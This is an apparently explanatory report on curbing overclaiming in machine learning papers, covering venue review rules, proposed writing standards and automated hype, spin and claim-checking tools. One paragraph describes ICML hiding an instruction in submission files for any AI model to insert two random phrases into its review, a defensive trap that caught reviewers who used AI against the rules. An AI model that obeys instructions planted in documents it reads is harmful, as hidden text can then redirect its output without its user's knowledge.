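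ICML made its question about claims less direct in 2026. ICML (2025) required reviewers to answer "Are the claims made in the submission supported by clear and convincing evidence?", name any problematic claims, and list the proofs and experiments they had checked. ICML (2026) instead asks reviewers to score soundness from 1 to 4, which covers both the methods and the evidence for the central claims. They must justify a score of 1 or 2, but they no longer have to list what they checked.

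Some people disliked the 2025 form. In the forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025), a complaint about "too much form-filling, not enough science" mentions the "claims & evidence" field. It is unclear whether such complaints led to the change. The same thread includes an account of a reviewer who wrote that a paper's theory seemed correct but that they hadn't checked it carefully. Such admissions are at least visible when reviewers have to state what they checked.

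The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing, and ACL Rolling Review organises their reviewing. It based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one but does not ask whether the abstract matches the paper. In the nearest item, it asks authors to describe limitations and reflect on the scope of their claims, for instance if they tested only a few languages. Authors also have to make clear whether a score comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs, which makes selective reporting harder.

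The table compares who judges claims at each venue and what can happen if authors break the rules. "Desk rejection" means that organisers reject a paper without relying on the reviewers' verdict.

| Venue | Who judges | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | The authors on the checklist, then reviewers | Desk rejection if the checklist is missing; a lower score if claims lack support |
| TMLR | Reviewers, who answer yes or no and explain why | No acceptance until the authors add evidence or reduce the claims |
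| ICML | Reviewers | A lower soundness score |
| ACL Rolling Review | The authors on the checklist, then reviewers | Desk rejection for systematically incomplete answers or for misleading ones |

ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) contains the ACL's warning about misleading checklist answers. Since EMNLP 2025, the ACL has published the completed checklist with each accepted paper, partly because it hopes authors will take more care over answers that anyone can read.

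### Rules in medicine and biology

Medicine has more specific rules. CONSORT, a widely used set of standards for reporting randomised trials, has had an extension for abstracts since 2008. Under the extension, an abstract should give the result for the main measure in each group, the effect size with its uncertainty, and any important harms. Authors who follow these rules can still overstate their conclusion, but they can't hide the main result. Showing the main result may be the more important protection, since Shinohara and colleagues found that overstated conclusions didn't sway doctors who could see the main results in full.

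The best evidence on enforcement comes from a 2012 BMJ study by Hopewell and colleagues, who checked 955 trial abstracts for nine items. The abstracts came from five leading medical journals and were published before and after the extension appeared. At *Annals of Internal Medicine* and *The Lancet*, whose editors actively enforced the extension, the average number of items per abstract immediately rose by 1.5. The BMJ, JAMA and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had no policy of enforcement, showed no such improvement. Two journals are a small sample, and their editors may also have been stricter in other ways, but the timing of the improvement makes it hard to attribute to a general trend. Even with enforcement, abstracts contained only about 5.4 of the nine items almost two years later.

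A machine learning conference could require authors to name their main benchmarks and report all of those results in the abstract. For a paper with few benchmarks, that could take one sentence. A paper with 40 could give the average result and the number of benchmarks on which the new method won.

Many medical journals also have style guides. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan cite an analysis by Hohmann and colleagues of 20 million health and medical abstracts over 70 years. Journals that enforced writing guidelines had steadier or improving readability compared with those that didn't. This is a correlation, and good copy editing may explain some of it, since a journal that can afford to enforce a style guide can probably also afford good copy editors. Readability also doesn't measure accuracy, since an exaggerated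 claim can be easy to read.

Medical style rules have not kept abstracts free of clutter. Rangarajan and Krishnan counted 4.30 acronyms per 100 words in biomedical abstracts in 2024, compared with 2.80 at NeurIPS. But they argue that medical acronyms are mostly shared vocabulary, whereas machine learning researchers invent many that never catch on. Positive words also became much more common in medical abstracts while these rules were in use.

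The biology journal eLife controls the words that reviewers and editors use to judge a paper. Since 2023 it has published each reviewed paper with a short assessment that rates the strength of the evidence as "exceptional", "compelling", "convincing", "solid", "incomplete" or "inadequate", and its importance on a separate scale from "landmark" down to "useful". eLife publishes the assessment even when it is unfavourable, so readers get a judgement of the claims from someone other than the authors.

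eLife's words for strength of evidence work less well. Hardwicke and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people with graduate degrees to rate imaginary studies described in those words. Only 15% put the words in the order that eLife intends. With a clearer set of words, 67% got the order right. Few readers would guess that "compelling" ranks above "convincing" without seeing the full list. Any venue that copies the idea should print the scale beside the rating.

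### Seven standards proposed for NeurIPS

In May 2026, Rangarajan and Krishnan proposed that NeurIPS try out seven writing standards at its 2027 conference and check the results a year later.

| Standard | Main requirement | Sign of success in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Acronym budget | At most two new acronyms per abstract, apart from those on an approved list | Median number of new acronyms 30% lower than in 2024 |
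| Readability threshold | A warning for hard-to-read abstracts, and in later years a compulsory revision | Average readability score five points higher |
| Citation standards | Three core citations named; every other citation supports a specific claim | Average number of citations steady or lower |
| Standalone figure | At least one figure that conveys the main contribution by itself | More than 80% of accepted papers have one |
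| Plain-language summary | 100 words for readers outside the subfield | 95% of accepted papers comply, and readers report better understanding |
| Acronym glossary | A machine-readable list of all acronyms in the paper | Every accepted paper has one |
| Audit tool | Open-source software that measures titles and abstracts | NeurIPS publishes results for the whole conference |

Rangarajan and Krishnan document the rise in promotional words, but none of the seven standards restricts them. Only the audit tool would report them, because it would calculate every measure in the paper. That could help organisers follow the trend across thousands of papers, but the rate would be a crude guide to any single abstract. The average recent NeurIPS abstract has about three promotional words, so adding or removing one "novel" would change its rate by about a third.

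The readability threshold might affect hype indirectly. It relies partly on the Flesch Reading Ease score, for which higher numbers mean easier text:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

In a 180-word abstract with typical NeurIPS averages of about 22 words per sentence and 1.94 syllables per word, deleting one four-syllable word raises the readability score by about one point. Authors could therefore reach the five-point target by cutting five words such as "remarkable". Cutting "potentially" would raise the score just as much, but that word might be the only sign that a claim is uncertain.

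Rangarajan and Krishnan want to anchor the threshold to the median readability of NeurIPS abstracts from 2022, which they describe as a way to prevent further decline. But half of the 2022 abstracts are less readable than that median, and abstracts have become harder to read since then. If NeurIPS set the threshold at the median, most authors would get a warning.

Some of the other targets would be too easy to meet. The average NeurIPS paper had about 61 references in 2022 and 55 in 2024, so the citation standard could appear successful without changing anything. NeurIPS already asks for a paragraph-length summary without jargon for each accepted paper, which covers much of the fifth standard. The requirement that each citation support a specific claim is the part of the proposal most relevant to overclaiming, but it concerns claims about other people's work.

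### A track for refutations

Another approach is to correct bad claims after publication. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that conferences have no good way to do this. A journal can attach a correction or force a retraction, but conferences generally leave both to the authors. Critics therefore publish on blogs or social media, where few people see the criticism and nobody reviews it. For example, one researcher found that a training method had seemed superior only because the baseline was badly tuned. The researcher reported this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, believing that the field wouldn't value one.

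Even published critiques may get little attention. A reply to a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) has 2% as many citations as the original.

The proposed track would publish peer-reviewed critiques at the same conferences as the original papers, with equal prestige. Researchers whose paper was criticised could take part in the review, and researchers could also submit critiques of their own work. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues chose the word "critiques" over "reproducibility" because a correct result can be presented misleadingly. They cite papers that predicted that future AI models would collapse when trained on the output of earlier ones. The predictions followed from the papers' assumptions, but the experiments trained each new model only on the previous model's output. Models trained on a more realistic mix of real and artificial data showed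 little or no decline.

This would be a good way to use scarce expertise. A reviewer has a few weeks to examine a paper that may never matter, whereas a critic can wait to see which papers become influential and then spend months on one of them. But the critiques would need reviewers too, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues complain that conferences already have too few qualified ones. They also acknowledge relying on anecdotes that probably have another side. Several of the critiques they cite, including those on model collapse, are by members of their own team, who would benefit if such work carried more prestige.

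Neither NeurIPS nor ICML appears to have adopted the track by 2026. NeurIPS's closest equivalent is a new category for negative results, which must be surprising and change how researchers think about an important question. A refutation of a famous claim might qualify, but a sound correction to an ordinary paper would not. TMLR is more open to such work, and its examples of what it could accept include a systematic study of whether a published method holds up, provided that other researchers can learn something from it.

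### Whether venues can enforce such rules

Conferences can punish violations severely when they have a reliable test for them. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML caught reviewers who had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway. For each submission, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file for any AI model to include both in its review. The chance of picking any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. People then checked every flagged review. The organisers found 795 reviews that broke the rule, written by 506 people, and desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

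Overclaims have no obvious sign that reviewers can check for. Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether an average gain justifies "state-of-the-art", and rerunning a paper's experiments can cost thousands of dollars. Reviewers are also overstretched. ACL Rolling Review (2026) received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 and describes a "reviewing crisis" in which submissions are growing far faster than the number of people able to review them. Venues that want enforceable rules about claims would do better to keep them narrow, such as requiring the abstract to include the results on all the main benchmarks.

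Compulsory forms can also produce boilerplate. Miletić and Falk found phrases, apparently from the ACL checklist, spreading through language-processing papers. Tran, Liu and Nguyen (2026) found a similar problem in *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research*, a review of 65 papers on AI and the teaching of social and emotional skills. Some researchers promised policy implications in a compulsory impact statement or an introduction, then never gave any. Two papers had a compulsory policy section, and one of those sections contained no policy implications.

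Two papers are far too few to estimate how often this happens, and Tran and colleagues write elsewhere that no paper had a section with "policy implications" in its heading. They still want journals to require such sections, but with closer scrutiny of what authors put in them. Requiring them has some merit, because a reviewer can see at once that a compulsory section is empty but may never notice what a paper without one has left out. A form works better if authors have to point to evidence, for example by naming the table that supports each claim in the abstract, because they can't do that with a stock sentence.

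Strict rules on wording may be hardest on researchers who write English as a second language. The proposed readability threshold would require an author with a low score to rewrite the abstract or justify its difficult passages in writing, either of which a fluent writer could do more quickly. Authors could run the audit tool before the deadline, and NeurIPS lets them use AI for editing without declaring it. But AI polishing tends to add words such as "comprehensive" and "crucial", so a readability rule could increase hype. Rules about content carry less of this risk. Stating the results on three benchmarks takes little skill in English, and TMLR counts poor presentation against a paper only if it makes the work materially harder to understand.

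Rangarajan and Krishnan also answer the objection that enforced standards would stifle creativity. They point out that leading medical journals have had strict style guides for decades without any measurable loss of creativity. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what those journals would have published without them, but a limit on acronyms is unlikely to make researchers less creative.

A venue that acts alone might lose attention to rivals with bolder abstracts. Qiu and colleagues found that boldly framed papers get more citations, and if the framing itself is the cause, a rule that made abstracts more modest would reduce citations. But the trial of altered press releases found no sign that more careful claims reduced news coverage. Large conferences also have little reason to fear that authors will leave. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, according to Schaeffer,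 Kazdan and colleagues, and few researchers would give up a chance of acceptance there to keep bolder wording in an abstract.

A bigger weakness is that conference rules don't cover what authors publish elsewhere. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints under their own names, and warns only that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review may break its anonymity rules. An author could therefore tone down the conference abstract while journalists and forecasters keep reading the original preprint. When NeurIPS accepts a paper, it could ask the authors to update the preprint to match, and an organiser could compare the two abstracts to check.

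## Software that compares claims with evidence

Conferences have too few reviewers to check every claim, so researchers have built software to help. Some programs flag promotional words, some look for spin, and some score whether a claim goes beyond the evidence in the same paper. They catch real faults, but they also flag many sound claims, and authors can evade them by changing the wording. For now, they are good enough for giving feedback to authors and reviewers, but not for deciding which papers a conference accepts.

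A program can do one of these jobs well and be useless at the others. A hype detector should flag the promotional abstract about the near-duplicate filter but not the spun abstract. A spin detector should flag only the spun abstract, and a claim scorer should flag that abstract's sweeping last sentence.

### Flagging promotional words

Batalo and colleagues expanded the deletion test into guidelines for judging an adjective in its sentence. Annotators first ask whether the adjective praises at all, which rules out phrases such as "first step". Praise counts as hype if any of these is true:

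- The word is an exaggeration in itself, such as "groundbreaking".
- Deleting it would lose little, and the sentence doesn't justify it.
- Another word strengthens it, as in "truly novel".
- It is paired with another promotional adjective.
- In doubtful cases, the sentence as a whole is promotional.

The sentence "We introduce a novel and powerful filter" fails for two reasons. It loses little without "novel", and that word is paired with "powerful".

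The researchers applied the guidelines to 537 sentences from NIH grant abstracts, each containing one of 11 adjectives about novelty, and labelled 392 (73%) as hype. They trained classifiers on four-fifths of the sentences and tested them on the rest, about 108.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of about 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "hype" | 73.1% | 79 |
| Best conventional classifier | 79.6% | 86 |
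| A person without the guidelines | 82.4% | 89 |
| GPT-4o mini with a broad definition of hype | 83.3% | 90 |
| BERT, trained further on the labelled sentences | 86.1% | 93 |

Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar, in *Automating the Detection of Promotional (Hype) Language in Biomedical Research*, describe the conventional classifier as "approximating the human baseline". Their scores differ by only three sentences, but neither is far above the 79 sentences that a program would get right by always answering "hype". A program that ignored context and gave each adjective its most common label would be right on 78.6% of the full set of 537 sentences, so the conventional classifier may have learned little about context.

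BERT's lead over the person is only four sentences, too few to show that it is better. The person also had only a broad definition of hype, and six of the eight hype sentences they missed contained "latest", a word the annotators had found difficult.

The classifiers haven't been tested on machine learning papers, and they cover just 11 words. Of the five promotional adjectives in the filter's abstract, they cover only "novel".

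### Detecting spin

*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) tested whether language models can help detect outcome switching, a kind of spin in which researchers report a different outcome from the one they planned. The models received a planned outcome and a reported one and had to decide whether the two matched.

Ajdovec and colleagues used 300 pairs to develop their method and 2,496 to test it. One annotator had labelled the pairs after consulting experts. In the test set, 21.4% of the pairs matched, so always answering "different" would have been right 79% of the time. A vote among three small, freely available models was right 90% of the time. Its F1 score, which balances missed matches against false ones, was 0.78. Older models trained specifically for the task had scored 0.87 to 0.90, though on data that included duplicates.

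Despite the 90% figure, the vote wrongly rejected 21% of true matches, though it wrongly accepted only about 7% of true mismatches. Each wrongly rejected match is a false alarm that makes an honest report look like outcome switching. If most reported outcomes in real trials match the plan, false alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms than in this test.

Ajdovec and colleagues found three common kinds of mistake in one model's answers. The model didn't know some medical terms and abbreviations, it misunderstood long sentences, and it accepted partial reports, such as "pain" when the planned outcome was pain severity and knee movement. Adding an instruction to reject partial reports improved the F1 scores of two of the four models they tried, but another then recognised only 33% of true matches, down from 58%. About one in ten of the models' explanations for their answers contained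 invented information. The work dates from 2024–25 and used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so current models would probably do better.

Larger models can judge a whole abstract. Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its forms. On the 60 abstracts from the SPIIN trial, the model identified all the spun versions and correctly judged 91% of the neutral ones to be free of spin. It then flagged 44.6% of 663 abstracts from leading psychiatry journals. If its error rates stayed the same, the true share would be about 39%. But real abstracts are probably harder to judge than SPIIN's, whose neutral versions can state that a treatment was "not more effective". Accuracy also depends on the instructions and the choice of model. The models that Yun and colleagues tested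 on the SPIIN abstracts were much less accurate on average, and those specialised in medicine did no better than other freely available ones.

In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) looked for spin without asking a model to recognise it. They asked OpenAI's o1 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal, first showing it only the abstract's conclusion and then the title and full abstract. If the model called a failed trial a success after seeing only the conclusion, but answered correctly after seeing the full abstract, the conclusion might be misleading.

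This happened with ten trials. Six conclusions never mentioned the main outcome, one highlighted a subgroup, and one mixed main and secondary outcomes. The other two correctly named the better treatment, but the model wrongly classified it as the new one. Koechli and colleagues conclude that the method is probably unsuitable for full automation but could alert authors and editors to unclear writing.

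This method could be adapted to machine learning. A model could answer "Did the filter help on every benchmark?" once from the last sentence of the spun abstract and once from the paper's results table. Different answers would reveal the spin. Checking for switched outcomes would be harder, because few machine learning papers name a main benchmark in advance.

### Scoring claims against a paper's own evidence

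The rhetorical score measures how boldly authors frame their results, but not whether the results support what they say. *RIGOURATE* attempts the second task, in five steps:

1. The researchers collected 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, choosing only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.
2. Eight language models voted on which sentences in the abstracts and introductions stated the authors' own claims. This produced about 10,600 claims, or 12 per paper.
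3. The models picked out supporting sentences, tables and figures from the rest of each paper. The researchers then trained a separate model to find such evidence by itself.
4. The models scored each claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once from the paper alone and once more with each peer review. They raised 51% of their scores after seeing a review and lowered 33%, but the average rise was only 0.028.
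5. The researchers trained smaller models to predict the average score from the claim and its evidence. The finished tool therefore doesn't need reviews and can assess a new paper.

Two people with PhD-level training rated 30 of the claims, and their ratings agreed with the language models' scores at 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly good for such a subjective task, but 30 claims is a very small sample. The best trained model, which imitates the language models' scores, agreed with them at 0.578 on a similar scale, with an average error of 0.15.

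The tool also has trouble finding evidence. The best search model's top 20 results included only 48% of the supporting passages, although even a perfect search would have missed some, because the average claim in the test had about 23. The researchers tested the scoring with evidence that the language models had already selected. In normal use, though, the tool could call a sound claim overstated because it had missed the table that supports it.

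Liao and colleagues had less success with a similar approach. They asked a language model to judge claims using only a sheet of facts extracted from each paper. They discarded the model's labels after two PhD students checked 40 of the claims and agreed with nine of the 12 labelled "supported" but none of the 12 labelled "overstated".

### Why half the flagged papers could be innocent

Suppose that 20% of papers overclaim. A tool has 80% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 80% of the papers that overclaim, and 80% specificity, meaning that it clears 80% of those that don't. Assume also that every paper clearly belongs to one group or the other. Out of 1,000 papers:

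| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Doesn't overclaim | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Half of the 320 flagged papers do not overclaim. A flag is still useful evidence, since it raises the probability of an overclaim from 20% to 50%. But at a conference with 24,000 submissions, the tool would wrongly flag about 3,800 papers. If only 5% of papers overclaimed, 83% of flags would be wrong. Raising specificity to 95% would cut the share of wrong flags in the original example from 50% to 20%.

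Even 80% specificity is hard to reach for a tool that checks claims one by one and flags a paper if it finds fault with any of them. If each sound paper makes 12 claims and the tool's errors are independent, the tool must pass about 98% of sound claims to pass 80% of sound papers.

*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that writes papers and checks its own claims. Nguyen and Bagci tested the claim checker on five AI-written papers in which people had marked five sentences as overstated and accepted 173. The checker caught three of the five overstated sentences and wrongly flagged 24 of the 173. Nguyen and Bagci then made it list what each study had not tested, such as "linear classifiers" in general when the study had tried only one kind. The new version caught four of the five and wrongly flagged 21.

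The software flagged four of the five sentences that people had judged overstated (80% sensitivity) and passed 88% of the sentences they had accepted (88% specificity). Because so few sentences were overstated, 21 of its 25 flags (84%) were on accepted sentences. At the same error rate, about four in five sound papers with 12 claims would get at least one flag. The results may also overstate the software's accuracy, since Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing the human labels, and five overstated sentences are too few for a reliable estimate of sensitivity.

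Checkers can look much better when the errors are planted. When Nguyen and Bagci deliberately exaggerated six claims in a finished paper, their checker found all six in each of three runs and raised only two false alarms. The overclaims that agents and people make by accident are probably subtler.

### How authors could pass without better evidence

Authors with access to a detector can keep rewriting a claim until it passes. *RIGOURATE* shows how much wording affects the score by testing several versions of one claim, from a paper about how language models represent sentences, against the same evidence. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, while one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

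The lower score is fair because the paper contains no formal proof, but the evidence is equally strong in both cases. In the safest version, the effect is only "one of several dynamics", which is so vague that almost any result would support it. A low score therefore shows that a claim is modest, but the research behind it may still be poor.

A language model could do this rewriting automatically, and AI reviewers might reward it, as they did in Liao and colleagues' tests. Those reviewers complained more about excessive caution in GPT-6-astra's heavily qualified rewrites than in its lightly polished ones, but still gave the heavily qualified rewrites higher scores.

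Leaving out results would lower the overstatement score even more effectively. If the team behind the filter dropped the third benchmark from the whole paper, the claim "accuracy rose on both benchmarks" would match all the evidence available to a tool. The claim would deserve a low score, although the paper would be more misleading than before.

Weak baselines cause the same problem without any intent to deceive. If a paper's table gives one second for a neural network and 100 seconds for a conventional program, the claim "100 times faster" matches the evidence. A good tool might flag an unequal comparison if the table also gives both methods' accuracy, but it can't detect a faster conventional program that the paper never mentions. McGreivy and Hakim found such faults because they knew the alternatives and ran some of them.

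A tool that searches other papers could sometimes suggest a missing baseline, but it may misreport what it finds. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested models on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgement, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it stated this clearly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Models also overstated what related papers had established. A tool with this fault could mark a true claim of novelty as false. Building the answer from the model's own judgement and separate checks of each cited paper raised the 8% to 95%, so the fault seems largely fixable.

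### What conferences can use these tools for now

Advising authors is the safest use of this software, because authors know their own work and can ignore a false alarm with little harm. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of an AI assistant that checked 234 NeurIPS papers against the conference's checklist. More than 70% of the authors surveyed found it useful, though some complained that it was inaccurate or too strict.

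Google's Paper Assistant Tool also examines proofs and experiments. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes offering it to authors before they submitted to ICML and to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 31% had run new experiments because of its feedback. New experiments are a better outcome than softer wording because they improve the evidence. But only 65% found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to respond. Jayaram and colleagues warn that fixing the obvious faults can make a weak paper look stronger, which leaves reviewers with more work.

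Reasonable evidence also supports giving reviewers a tool's findings as a prompt. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference added a labelled AI review, without a score, to each of 22,977 papers for less than $1 per paper. About 54% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 14% of the reviewers and organisers who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

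In a separate test, the AAAI system found 64% of 783 errors that the researchers had planted in published papers. It found only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance, even though it could search the web. The test didn't measure false alarms, and respondents thought AI reviews were more likely than human ones to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues.

A reviewer can quickly confirm a contradiction within a paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which collects scientists' comments on AI reviews of papers in Nature journals, includes a case where GPT-5.2 found that the phrase "no passivation" (no protective coating) in an abstract contradicted a figure caption that described a coating. A useful warning would quote both passages, since a score of 0.7 alone gives a reviewer nothing to check. Reviewers should also be free to ignore the warning.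 In ICLR's randomised trial of AI feedback on more than 20,000 reviews, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), reviewers could ignore the feedback, and it played no part in acceptance decisions.

No current evidence supports using a claim detector to reject papers automatically. *RIGOURATE* says a high score should lead to closer human review, not rejection. Automatic rejection would also give authors a reason to write to satisfy the detector, a danger some AAAI respondents raised about AI reviews. Before trying it, a conference would need to measure how often the detector wrongly flags ordinary human-written papers, then check whether papers that pass after rewriting have better evidence or only more cautious wording.
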